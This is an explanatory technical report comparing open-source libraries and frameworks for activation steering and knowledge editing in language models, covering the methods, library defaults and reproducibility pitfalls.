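# Open-source toolkits for comparing steering and editing methods in language models

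## What steering and editing do, and why comparing them needs shared code

Activation steering and knowledge editing change how a language model behaves after training. Steering changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word, and leaves its weights fixed. Editing changes the weights, usually with a small update aimed at particular facts. Researchers first published most of these methods one at a time, each with its own repository, models and scoring script. *EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described the steering methods then available as fragmented, each needing custom code and considerable expertise. A year later, *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) still found that methods came with their own requirements, which made direct comparison hard. Both papers present toolkits that put many methods behind one interface.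 The older EasyEdit does this for editing, and pyvene is a lower-level library for reading and changing activations. With tools like these, researchers can investigate how much of a reported gap between two methods comes from the surrounding code rather than the methods themselves.

### The residual stream, hooks and the steering formula

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next token. At every token position it keeps a vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. This vector starts as the token's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for that token, and each layer computes an update from it and adds the result to it. Its length runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.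 Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one position to another, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Research on editing uses the same description of the model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and changing facts inside a model, begins its background with the residual stream.

What a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Steering depends on the same being true of a vector added by an outside program. The program adds the vector through a hook, a function attached to some part of the network. PyTorch, the software in which researchers commonly run these models, supports hooks directly. According to the documentation for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, which attaches a hook to every module at once, the hook runs each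 time a module has computed its output, and if the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output. Removing the hook restores the model to its original state.

The basic steering operation is one addition:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, *v* is a steering vector with the same number of dimensions, and α is the strength. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of ways to control language models, applies this same addition to vectors from several methods, which differ mainly in how they obtain *v*.

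### Contrastive activation addition, step by step

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is a simple method and the one discussed most often in the rest of this report. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tested it on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change).

The data consists of contrastive pairs, each built from a multiple-choice question with two options, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One copy of the question ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the opposite letter. The number of pairs ranged from 290 for corrigibility to 1,000 for sycophancy and hallucination.

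The model then processes every prompt, and the code records the residual stream at layer *L*, at the position of the answer letter. Since the two prompts in a pair differ by one token, subtracting one recording from the other removes most of what they share. The steering vector is the average of these differences over all *N* pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_L(p_i, c_i^{+}) - a_L(p_i, c_i^{-})\right]$$

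where *a* is the recorded activation, *p* the question, and *c*⁺ and *c*⁻ the two answer letters. An average of differences equals a difference of averages, so the arithmetic is the same as in DiffMean, the method that Wu and colleagues test under that name. The inputs are not the same, though. They average over all the tokens of unpaired positive and negative examples and then scale the result to unit length. Panickssery and colleagues take one position per prompt and bring the vectors for their seven behaviours to a common magnitude.

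The next step is to choose the layer and strength. Panickssery and colleagues first tested every layer at strengths of 1 and −1, looking for the largest effect on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. The best layer was 13 or close to it in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, and usually 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. They then varied the strength at the best layer only. They acknowledge that this order could skew the choice of layer, because the residual stream grows in magnitude with depth and each layer might work best at a different strength.

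During generation, the code adds αv at every token position after the user's prompt. Large values of α degrade the text, so α has to stay small; the published examples use 2 and −2. On the multiple-choice questions, setting α to 1 at layer 13 raised the 13B model's average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and setting it to −1 lowered the probability to 0.45. For sycophancy, the same procedure had almost no effect in the intended direction; the score went from 0.63 to 0.60 with the vector added.

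### Other routes to the same goal

Miehling and colleagues sort methods by where they act: the prompt, the weights or architecture, the internal state during a run, or the decoding step that turns probabilities into text. Activation steering acts on the internal state, while its main competitors act elsewhere.

A knowledge-editing method takes a request (a question and its new answer) and computes a small change ΔW to one or more weight matrices so that the model gives the new answer. Ideally, the edited model also gives that answer to paraphrases of the question and leaves unrelated facts alone. The change is saved with the model, whereas a steering vector acts only while the hook is in place. Steering can also change factual answers. For example, Xu and colleagues show a steered model that names a different US president than before.

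Prompting means asking for the behaviour in words. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it is the obvious baseline for any steering method. In the 13B results of Panickssery and colleagues, the steering vector alone scored higher than a system prompt alone on four of the seven behaviours and lower on the other three. For corrigibility, the two together scored 0.93, compared with 0.79 for the prompt alone and 0.83 for the vector alone. The system prompts were about a sentence each, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that more work on the wording might have produced stronger ones. How steering ranks against prompting therefore depends partly on how much effort went into finding a good prompt.

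Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the wanted behaviour. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned on the same questions they used for their vectors. Fine-tuning took about ten minutes on two GPUs, while making a vector took five minutes or less on one. They did not tune the learning rate or the number of passes over the data, so this baseline too could have been stronger.

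Steering vectors can also come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Each feature has an encoder vector, used to measure how strongly the feature is present, and a decoder vector, which is the feature's direction in activation space and serves as the steering vector *v*. This method doesn't require contrastive pairs, but a person or, more often, another language model has to work out what the feature means. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor performance of SAEs on their benchmark to shallow labels, which don't necessarily mean that the directions are bad.

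### What a comparison has to fix

Comparing two methods requires settling at least eight things: the exact model checkpoint, the training examples, the layer, the token positions, the strength, the baseline, the decoding settings and the scoring. Separate repositories can differ on all of them, even when they implement nominally the same method. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) set out to follow the CAA protocol, but their choices differ from the original in several rows of the table below. The benchmark by Wu and colleagues shares hardly any of the original's choices.

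| Decision | Panickssery and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 Chat, 7B and 13B | Llama 2 Chat 7B, Qwen 1.5 Chat 14B | Gemma 2 instruction-tuned, 2B and 9B |
| Training examples | 290 to 1,000 pairs per behaviour | 40% of each of 40 datasets | 144 examples per concept, half of them positive |
| Layer | Best in a sweep on the test questions | Best in a sweep on a validation split | 10 and 20 (2B), 20 and 31 (9B) |
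| Token positions | All after the user's prompt | Last token only | Each token |
| Strength | Small factors such as 1 and 2, positive and negative | Seven factors from −1.5 to 1.5 | Best of 14 factors, separately for each concept |
| Baseline | System prompts, fine-tuning | Unsteered model under several prompts | Prompts written by a language model, several kinds of fine-tuning |
| Decoding | No stated sampling settings for free text | None needed, since the score comes from logits | Up to 128 tokens |
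| Scoring | Probability of the matching answer; GPT-4 ratings of free text | Difference between two logits, as a slope over factors | Language-model ratings from 0 to 2 |

(Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities.)

Token position has at least one more variant. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) also presents its method as CAA, but adds the vector at every position, including the prompt. The strength row also mixes units. Wu and colleagues multiply the steering factor by the largest activation they observed for the concept, so a factor of 1 in their benchmark is a different amount of perturbation from a factor of 1 in the CAA paper. Miehling and colleagues demonstrate CAA on the 7B Llama 2 Chat model at layer 15 with a factor of −10, whereas the original examples use layer 13 and −2. None of these choices is wrong,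 but they mean that "CAA" in a table of results refers to a family of procedures.

Results also depend on how the experimenter picks the settings. Choosing the layer by its performance on the test questions, as in the original CAA sweep, tends to inflate the method's score slightly. Wu and colleagues avoid this for the steering factor by splitting the ten instructions for each concept into two sets of five, then picking the factor on one set and scoring on the other.

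Whether a high score means more or less of a behaviour can depend on a detail in an appendix. In the CAA paper, a high "Survival Instinct" rating means the model is comfortable with being switched off, and the "positive" system prompt for that behaviour tells the model not to care about survival. A programmer who relied only on the behaviour's name would get the result backwards.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

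The literature on reproducibility uses its key terms inconsistently. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility programme, reserves "replicable" for the same analysis on different data. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) uses the word for work repeated by another team with its own code. A passage in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) would reserve it for nearly the opposite, regenerating published results from the original code and data. It is safer to state what changed and what stayed the same, and *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) has a three-part scheme along those lines.

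The weakest claim is that rerunning the same code on the same data should give the same number. As *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) warns, that number can still be wrong, because a rerun repeats any error in the code or data.

A reimplementation is new code for the same method, run on the same data, and it should give almost the same number. If it does, that is evidence that the result comes from the method as its inventors described it and does not depend on an unreported detail of their code. We also need to check how independent the new code is. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that EasyEdit2 includes portions of the source code of CAA and of the AxBench benchmark, so agreement between these codebases is weaker evidence than agreement between codebases written independently.

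An extension tests whether a finding holds on new models or new data, where nobody expects the same number. Tan and colleagues got mixed results. Their sweep again picked layer 13 for the 7B Llama 2 Chat model, but when they looked at single inputs instead of averages, they found several datasets in which the vector pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way. Since they had changed the token position and the score as well as the data, we cannot tell from their results how much each change contributed.

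Source code shows what a program computes and which defaults it applies. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* argues that without it, nobody can resolve a disagreement between two implementations of a supposedly identical method. However, reading the code does not establish that running it produces a published number.

Comparing methods in one codebase gives each the same model, data and scorer, so differences in these can't explain a gap between the methods' scores. But a shared setting, such as the layer, may happen to suit one method better, and the common code may contain bugs. Rerunning the comparison will not expose either problem.

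A replication tests whether a result survives reimplementation, or whether it extends to a new setting if the model or data changes too. A failed replication is hard to interpret when several choices changed at once. Only an experiment that changes a single choice can measure how much that choice contributes to a reported difference. For instance, an experiment could add the steering vector at the last token and then at all tokens, keeping everything else fixed. The measured effect holds for the model and task tested, and may well be different for others.

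## How intervention libraries read and change activations

Intervention libraries attach to a model to read and change its activations. The user decides which change to make and how to judge the result. The libraries make token position a separate setting, so an experiment can change it and keep everything else the same. When the user leaves a setting blank, the library uses a default, and defaults differ between libraries.

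### pyvene: interventions written as data

*pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is a library that works on language models, recurrent networks and image models built in PyTorch. Its package-index page, Stanford NLP's *A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions*, lists version 0.1.8 in 2026.

pyvene has a small vocabulary, which Wu (2024), in *Introduction to pyvene*, defines. The base is the input whose run the user wants to change. The source supplies the new values, and can be a second input or a fixed vector. The component is the part of the network to act on, such as one layer's MLP output. The unit is the axis along which the user picks locations, usually token position. Unit locations give the exact positions, and an optional list of subspaces narrows the change to particular dimensions.

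The user writes the static part of this as a Python dictionary. For instance, this entry describes adding a vector to the residual stream as it leaves the layer numbered 13:

```python
{"layer": 13, "component": "block_output",
 "intervention_type": pv.AdditionIntervention}
```

pyvene then wraps the original model and attaches hooks of two kinds. Getter hooks save activations and setter hooks overwrite them. If the source is a second input, the getters record its activations and the setters write them into the base run. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching. It shows what a set of activations does: if values from "The capital of Italy is" push the model's answer for Spain towards Rome, those values carry information about the country. A fixed source vector needs no second run. Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.interventions* lists the built-in operations,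 which include replacing, adding, subtracting, zeroing, adding noise, collecting activations without changing them, and acting on the features of an SAE.

Token positions are easy to get wrong even with a format this explicit. The pyvene library counts from zero, so location 3 in "The capital of Spain is" is the fourth token, "Spain". The tutorial confirms this, since a hand-written mask that zeroes index 3 gives the same output as the pyvene configuration. Comments in the pyvene paper and Wu's definition of unit locations both call location 3 the third token, although the paper correctly calls it the fourth elsewhere. Anyone who followed the comments to change "Spain" would enter location 4 and change "is" instead.

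To test the library, Wu, Geiger and colleagues rebuilt a well-known experiment on where GPT-2 XL stores facts. The code adds noise to the embeddings of the subject in "The Space Needle is in downtown", which makes the model less likely to answer "Seattle". It then restores clean activations at one location at a time and records how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers. The main loop takes about 20 lines. The reimplementation succeeded in that its heat maps show the same early and late sites as the original paper's, but this is a visual comparison for one prompt.

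### From a configuration to a changed answer

Wu's tutorial includes a complete steering run on the 7B Llama 2 Chat model. It uses vectors from inference-time intervention, an earlier method that shifts attention activations to make answers more truthful. The steps are:

1. The script loads a file of ready-made vectors from that method's own repository, one for each layer.
2. It builds one dictionary entry for every layer whose vector isn't all zeros. Each entry names the output of the layer's attention block as the component and the stored vector as the source, with addition as the operation.
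3. pyvene wraps the model and attaches the hooks.
4. The script asks for a cure for insomnia that always works, and generates up to 64 tokens, always taking the most probable one.

The attention block adds its output to the residual stream, so this is the same addition as in the steering formula, made partway through the layer. Without the vectors, the model began by describing insomnia as a common sleep disorder. With them, it began by saying that no single cure works for everyone. Both runs used the same prompt and decoding, so the vectors caused the difference, but one question isn't enough to show that the model became more truthful in general.

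The script then uploads the intervention to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The upload is about 0.14 MB because it contains the intervention but not the model. A second script downloads it, attaches it to a fresh copy of Llama 2 Chat and prints an answer with the same opening. This is a practical way to share the exact vectors and locations behind a result.

A saved intervention is an incomplete record of an experiment, however. By default the file leaves out the model's weights, so the user has to supply the right checkpoint. If the source values come from other examples, the user needs those examples too. Here the vectors came from another repository, and the saved file doesn't contain what a reader would need to recompute them. Wu also notes that saving works with the supported intervention types; an ordinary Python function is quicker to write but can't be saved this way.

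### Interventions while the model generates text

A hook runs every time its module runs, which is once per time step in a recurrent network and once per new token when a language model generates text. pyvene therefore keeps a counter with each hook so that the hook can act only at a chosen step. Wu, Geiger and colleagues present this as an advantage over earlier libraries, whose hooks do not track time steps.

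Pyvene's documentation is inconsistent about where interventions apply by default during generation. The paper describes interventions at any prompt position or any selected decoding step. In one of its examples, the embedding of "happy" or "sad", scaled by 0.3, is added at every layer and step while a small model tells a story. But Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.intervenable base.IntervenableModel*, the reference page for the main class, describes the generation function as supporting interventions in the prompt only. The same page lists an `intervene_on_prompt` setting for the function that defaults to False. The page has no version number, and the prompt-only description is probably left over from an earlier release. At least one user ran into the same problem, and Ecosyste.ms' *Issues* lists an open pyvene issue titled "Confusion over what generation currently does".

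A short test can show whether an installed version of pyvene steers the prompt or only the generated text. The first new token depends only on the prompt, so if a very large vector changes that token, pyvene is steering the prompt. If only later tokens change, it is steering only the generated text. This distinction matters for CAA, which adds its vector only after the user's prompt.

### Trainable interventions and pyreft

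The source of an intervention doesn't have to be a fixed vector. pyvene can also train the intervention while the model stays frozen. Its main example is distributed alignment search, which looks for a small subspace that carries one piece of information. The operation is:

$$h_b \leftarrow h_b + R^{\top}(R h_s - R h_b)$$

Here *h*ᵦ is the base activation, *h*ₛ is the source activation, and *R* is a matrix with a few perpendicular rows of unit length. The formula replaces the part of the base activation that lies in the subspace spanned by those rows with the corresponding part of the source activation, and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts *R* until the swap has the desired effect. In the paper's example, the base is a sentence about Spain's capital, the source is about Italy's, and the target answer is "Rome". With a one-dimensional subspace in the smallest GPT-2 model, *R* has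 only 768 numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues used this method to compare reading gender information in Pythia-6.9B with changing it, using sentences in which a name determines the next pronoun. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, reached 100% accuracy at nearly every layer and position, but the trained intervention could change the pronoun at far fewer of them. A direction can therefore be easy to read and still have little effect on the output, which is a reason to test steering vectors by using them to steer the model.

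Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) uses trainable interventions to adapt a model to a task. In its low-rank form, the new values come from a learned function of the activation itself instead of a second input:

$$h \leftarrow h + R^{\top}(W h + b - R h)$$

Training fits *R*, *W* and *b*. If *W* equals *R*, the formula reduces to *h* + *R*ᵀ*b*, which adds a fixed vector to *h*, so ordinary steering is a special case. For activations with 4,096 numbers and a rank of 4, one intervention has 32,772 trainable numbers.

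Stanford NLP packages this as pyreft, which lets users configure the rank and other settings. It works with Hugging Face language models and can run alongside LoRA. The developers claim that it needs fewer parameters than other fine-tuning methods and performs more robustly. pyreft depends on pyvene for its hooks. For example, according to Safety's release record, *Pyreft*, version 0.0.9 needed a change in pyvene to support training across several GPUs.

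A pyreft result therefore depends on the versions of both packages. Stanford NLP's *Releases* records that pyvene 0.1.2 removed the orthogonal initialisation for distributed alignment search, a change labelled minor that alters where training starts. The reference page lists the defaults for pyvene's built-in training function as the Adam optimiser, a linear learning-rate schedule and a starting rate of 0.001. If a paper reports only "trained with pyvene", a reader who repeats the training will get whatever initialisation and defaults their installed version uses.

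### TransformerLens and nnsight

Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released TransformerLens in 2022. Version 2 rebuilds each supported model in its own code, with a named hook point at every intermediate step. The names are the same for GPT-2 and Llama, so an analysis script needs few changes to work with a different model. However, someone has to write and check a conversion for each architecture. pyvene also has common names for the main components, but it attaches them to the original model.

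The conversion can change the activations. The standard loading function in TransformerLens 2 processes the weights by default to make the model easier to analyse. The processed model predicts the same probabilities up to rounding, but some of its internal numbers differ:

| Option | Activations that change | Effect on a steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| `center_writing_weights` | The residual stream, in models with LayerNorm | The vector loses its mean and usually becomes slightly shorter |
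| `fold_ln` | Values just after each normalisation step | A vector recorded there has a different scale in each dimension |
| `fold_value_biases` | Value vectors inside attention | None for a vector in the residual stream |
| `center_unembed` | Logits, all shifted by the same amount | None; differences between logits stay the same |

Centring is the option most relevant to steering. LayerNorm, the normalisation step in GPT-2, subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates before doing anything else. Adding the same number to every coordinate of the residual stream therefore has no effect on the next layer, and TransformerLens can remove that average without changing the predictions. If *v* is the original steering vector and *v̄* the average of its *d* coordinates, the vector from the processed model is

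$$v' = v - \bar v\,\mathbf{1}, \qquad \lVert v' \rVert^2 = \lVert v \rVert^2 - d\,\bar v^2$$

where **1** is a vector of ones. Adding *v* or *v′* with the same factor gives the same output in GPT-2. But if a researcher first scales each vector to unit length, the same factor gives a larger push with *v′*. Methods that remove a direction from the activations can differ as well, because they depend on the projection onto that direction. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 use a normalisation step that doesn't subtract the average, so TransformerLens skips centring for them. The function `from_pretrained_no_processing` turns off all four options, and it is the safer choice for vectors that will run in another library.

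Layer numbers also need checking because Hugging Face's list of hidden states starts with the embeddings. The entry at index 13 is therefore the output of layer 12 in pyvene.

nnsight leaves the original model in place and defers the user's operations. The user writes ordinary Python that reads or changes a module's output, and nnsight runs those lines when the model reaches that module. This is convenient for unusual interventions, since any calculation can go in the block. It also allows the model to run on a remote machine, which helps when it is too large for the user's own. Wu, Geiger and colleagues contrast this style with their own: in nnsight and other earlier libraries an intervention is code that runs, while in pyvene it is a description that a user can save.

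Wu's tutorial runs pyvene on top of nnsight, and both routes return the same GPT-2 attention weights, within numerical tolerance. The tutorial's output includes a warning that pyvene's support for nnsight is very limited, and remote execution was unfinished in that version.

Much of this software relies on PyTorch hooks. *Implementing activation steering* points out that TransformerLens and baukit, a smaller library, both use them internally. It also lists a method that needs no hook: adding the vector to one of the model's bias terms. This has the same effect as adding the vector at every token, but it changes the model's weights until someone reverses the edit.

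### The small steering-vector libraries

Some libraries handle only the steps from contrastive pairs to a steered model. One of them, steering-vectors, draws on the CAA code and the earlier representation engineering project, which also extracts directions from contrasting prompts. Both of those codebases replace whole model layers with custom wrappers, which somebody has to write for each kind of model. The package's stated reason for using hooks instead is to avoid these wrappers. As of February 2026, *Steering vectors for transformer language models in Pytorch / Huggingface* lists version 0.12.2 of the package.

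According to steering-vectors' *train_steering_vector*, extraction takes pairs of positive and negative strings, reads the activations at the final token of each, and averages the differences at every layer. The page doesn't mention rescaling. In *Source code for steering_vectors.steering_vector*, the hook multiplies the vector by 1 and adds it to the layer's output at all tokens, at every layer that has a vector. Neither page gives a version number.

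A user who accepts every default therefore gets something quite different from CAA, which adds one vector at one layer. The residual stream carries earlier changes forward, so the difference recorded at layer 20 already includes much of what was present at layer 10, and adding the full difference at each layer counts that part repeatedly. To follow the CAA paper, the user has to pick a single layer and restrict which tokens are steered. The user may also need to change the read position, because if each prompt ends with a bracket after the answer letter, the final token is the bracket.

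steering-vectors' *Advanced usage* recommends the setting `min_token_index` for steering only the model's response, and demonstrates it on a single forward pass. During generation, however, this setting can leave the response unsteered. The source code rebuilds its token mask on every pass, counting from the start of that pass. Hugging Face normally stores earlier results and processes one new token at a time, so each new token has index 0. With a minimum index of 10, the code would steer the prompt from its eleventh token onwards, then leave every token processed after the first pass unsteered, without an error message. The alternative setting, `token_indices`, does produce an error if the user passes it to `apply` alone, because `apply` also sets `min_token_index` to 0 and the code doesn't allow both.

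repeng extracts its vectors differently. It takes the difference between the activations at the last token of each positive and negative prompt, then runs principal component analysis (PCA) at each layer and keeps the direction along which the differences vary most. That direction has unit length by construction. The user chooses the layers when wrapping the model, and repeng adds the vector at all tokens. In repeng's *representation engineering / control vectors*, the example wraps 13 of Mistral-7B's 32 layers. It gives no version number.

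PCA and an average of differences can disagree completely. bamdad, in *Two bugs in repeng*, describes a case in which every pair has the same positive prompt *p* and a different negative prompt *n*ᵢ. PCA begins by subtracting the average difference, which leaves

$$(p - n_i) - (p - \bar n) = -(n_i - \bar n)$$

The positive prompt cancels out, so the result describes only how the negative prompts vary. This follows from the algebra alone, as does the fact that PCA removes the average difference from any dataset, which is the quantity CAA keeps. When the positive prompts vary, as they normally do, PCA may still find the concept because pairs differ in how strongly they express it. Bamdad makes no claim about that case.

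According to the same report, repeng gave different vectors for identical inputs because, for models of ordinary size, its PCA used a randomised algorithm without a fixed seed. For weak or abstract concepts, the cosine similarity between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. These measurements come from one user, who also submitted a one-line fix. Saving the vector and the code version avoids the problem for later runs.

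Dialz, from 2025, also supports creating contrastive datasets and visualising results. One of its published examples steers Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 with a strength of 1 on layers 10 to 19. Like the repeng example, it applies vectors to a range of layers, so neither strength is directly comparable with that of a single-layer CAA run.

| Setting | steering-vectors (documentation for 0.12.x) | repeng (published example and recipe) |
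|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Average of differences | First principal component of differences |
| Token read | Final | Final |
| Length of vector | No rescaling mentioned | 1 |
| Layers steered | Every layer with a vector; all by default | Chosen by the user; 13 in the example |
| Tokens steered | All | All |

### What remains for the user

These libraries use a given vector to change activations at a chosen layer and set of positions, so the user doesn't have to write model-specific code. They help much less with judging whether the change worked. Users must supply the metric for pyvene's evaluation function and the loss for its training function. steering-vectors accepts any pairs of strings, without checking that they differ only in the target behaviour. Its multiplier defaults to 1 rather than to a value found by search.

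Two teams can use the same release of a library and still differ on training data, layer, strength, baseline and scoring. Stanford NLP's *Who are we?* lists AxBench, pyvene and pyreft as the work of one group. AxBench supplies the data, baselines and scoring that pyvene and pyreft leave to the user.

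## How multi-method frameworks put different methods behind one interface

Multi-method frameworks include steering or editing methods already written, so the user picks a method by name instead of programming it with hooks. Most also generate the model's responses and score them. The user still has to choose settings for each method, which are often in configuration files separate from the script that runs the experiment.

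### EasyEdit: editor, method and evaluation

EasyEdit is a toolkit for knowledge editing, first released in 2023. According to its README, the code has three components. The editor handles the type of task, such as editing facts in a text model or captions in a model that also takes images. The method computes the edit, and the evaluation component scores the model before and after the edit.

Most of the methods belong to one of three families. Locate-then-edit methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, find the layers that store a fact and calculate a change to their weights. Meta-learning methods, such as MEND, train a second network that turns a requested edit into a weight change. Memory-based methods keep the new facts outside the original weights. One of these, IKE, puts examples of edits in the prompt and changes no weights.

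In the README's main example, the user loads the settings for MEND on GPT-2 XL and asks for three edits, one of which changes Watts Humphrey's university from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the University of Michigan. The user can also list prompts that the edits should not affect, such as one about Larry Bird's profession. The editor returns the edited model and the scores. To use ROME instead, the user loads ROME's settings and keeps the same questions and answers.

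The methods differ in the preparation they need, however. MEND and the memory-based method SERAC must be trained on a separate set of edits before they can make their first edit, and EasyEdit includes a trainer for this. ROME doesn't need this training. A comparison between MEND and ROME therefore depends on how well MEND was trained, but the only information about that training in the edit's settings file is the location of a saved checkpoint.

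One setting, `sequential_edit`, changes what the scores measure. If it is False, EasyEdit restores the original weights after each edit, so each edit is tested on its own. If it is True, the edits accumulate and EasyEdit evaluates them after the last one, when later edits may have damaged earlier ones. Readers can't tell which setting was used if a paper reports only "ROME, run with EasyEdit". According to the README, results can also fluctuate slightly with the GPU type and the version of Transformers, the Hugging Face library that loads and runs the models.

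Not every method works with every model. EasyEdit's 2026 README lists eight families of language models. Fine-tuning, MEND and IKE work with all eight, ROME and MEMIT with seven, and AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, with two.

### EasyEdit2: making a vector and applying it

EasyEdit2 is in the same repository but has a new architecture, because steering needs adjustable strength and an easy way to undo the change. Xu, Wang and colleagues split the work between a vector generator, which computes steering vectors from training data, and a vector applier, which attaches them to a wrapped model. A dataset module converts different file formats into a common form, and evaluators score the responses using rules, classifiers or an LLM judge.

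The settings have two levels. A top-level file controls the whole run, including which data to use and what to evaluate. Below it, each method typically has one file for generating a vector and another for applying it, so users can compute a vector once and test it at several strengths.

The project page of ZJUNLP, the group that develops both tools, has a short script for a complete run. With CAA selected in the settings, it works like this:

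1. The script loads the top-level file.
2. The user supplies one contrastive pair. The question is "How do you feel now?" In the positive answer the model is filled with joy, and in the negative answer it has no feelings.
3. The generator runs the model on both versions and subtracts the activations at the chosen layer.
4. The applier attaches the vector to the model with its steering factor.
5. The steered model answers two new questions, one of them about its hobbies.
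6. A reset command removes the vector.

With a single pair, the average in the CAA formula disappears and the vector is just one difference:

$$v = a_L(q, c^{+}) - a_L(q, c^{-})$$

The vector contains more than the difference in emotion, because one of the two answers is an exclamation and the other a denial. The original CAA experiments limited this problem by averaging over hundreds of pairs whose members differed by one letter. Steering from a single example is convenient, as Xu, Wang and colleagues advertise, but the resulting vector is a poor stand-in for CAA in a comparison.

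The settings files, rather than the script, specify the method (CAA), the layer and the steering factor, so anyone repeating the run needs those files too. Xu, Wang and colleagues publish theirs in the repository. For their experiments, they chose layer 24 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 16 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The other methods in the paper use one or both of the same two modules. LM-Steer learns a linear transformation of the output embeddings, the vectors that turn the model's final activation into a score for each possible token. EasyEdit2 also supports steering with SAE features, and Steering Target Atoms (STA) computes a CAA vector and then refines it with an SAE. Prompts, whether written by hand or generated automatically, use only the applier. The applier can also combine several methods in one model.

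Users can load ready-made vectors from a library and merge them in several ways, which give different results. Suppose two vectors have 3 and −1 in the same dimension. A linear merge with equal weights gives 1. TIES, which researchers developed for merging model weights, first drops small values, then picks the sign with the larger total and averages only the values with that sign, which gives 3. DARE TIES also drops values at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. The merged vectors can differ in direction and length, so the same steering factor can have a different effect on each.

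EasyEdit2 includes parts of the LM-Steer repository, as well as the CAA and AxBench code mentioned earlier. Reusing code makes the framework's version less likely to differ from the original, but it also copies any bugs in that code.

Decoding methods are an exception to the common interface. Xu, Wang and colleagues name them as a category that EasyEdit2 supports, but say they have only reserved an interface and will add the methods later. EasyEdit itself gained two decoding methods for reducing hallucination, DoLa and DeCo, in October 2024, before EasyEdit2 existed. EasyEdit's README also lists later additions to EasyEdit2: the steering method RePS and initial support for AxBench-style evaluation in July 2025, and a unified steering workflow in July 2026. It doesn't announce a decoding method for EasyEdit2, so anyone who needs one would need to check the code.

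### AI Steerability 360: four kinds of control

IBM Research released AI Steerability 360 in March 2026. IBM's documentation calls every steering method a control and sorts controls into four categories. Miehling and colleagues describe the categories by how they change the model's distribution over responses, $p_\theta(x)$, where *x* is the prompt and θ the weights:

- An input control rewrites the prompt, giving $p_\theta(\sigma(x))$. Few-shot prompting, which adds solved examples to the prompt, works this way.
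- A structural control changes the weights or the architecture, giving $p_{\theta'}(x)$. Fine-tuning and knowledge editing belong here.
- A state control attaches hooks *h* that change activations or attention during a run, giving $p_\theta^h(x)$. CAA is one example. Another is PASTA, which makes the model attend more to chosen parts of the prompt, such as the instructions.
- An output control changes how the program picks tokens, giving $d(p_\theta)(x)$. DeAL, for instance, searches ahead through possible continuations for ones that meet a goal.

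These categories describe how a program implements a method, so the same change to a model can fall into different categories. Adding a steering vector at every token is a state control if it is done through a hook, but a structural control if the vector is added to a bias term, even though the model's output is the same.

Anyone who adds a method to the toolkit has to write one main function, which rewrites the prompt, trains the weights, returns the hooks or generates the text, depending on the method's category. A steering pipeline, an object that holds a model and a list of controls, handles everything else. Its `steer()` command does any training the controls need, and `generate()` then works like Hugging Face's `generate()`. With an empty list, the pipeline runs the unsteered model, so the baseline uses the same code as the steered versions.

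A pipeline can contain controls from different categories. For example, Miehling and colleagues combine PASTA with DeAL on a test of truthfulness. They think the two may work well together because PASTA's emphasis on the instruction produces better candidates for DeAL to search. Checking this explanation would require looking at the candidates as well as the final score.

### Steering methods as interchangeable parts

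Within state controls, the toolkit further divides activation steering into four components. An estimator learns something from data, usually a vector. A selector determines where to intervene, a transform changes the activations there, and a gate determines at each step whether the transform should act. Miehling and colleagues have built three methods this way: CAA; activation addition (ActAdd), an earlier method that needs only one pair of prompts; and inference-time intervention, the method behind the truthfulness vectors in the pyvene tutorial.

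| Part | ActAdd | CAA | Inference-time intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator | One pair of prompts, with a vector for each token position | Average difference over many pairs, giving one vector | A probe for each attention head |
| Selector | One layer | One layer | The heads with the most accurate probes |
| Transform | Adds scaled vectors to the residual stream | Adds a scaled vector to the residual stream | Adds a shift to each selected head |
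| Gate | Always open | Always open | Always open |

(An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel inside a layer's attention block.)

This makes controlled experiments easier, since a researcher can replace one part and keep the others. For example, a researcher could combine a new estimator with CAA's selector, transform and gate, so any change in the score would come from the vector.

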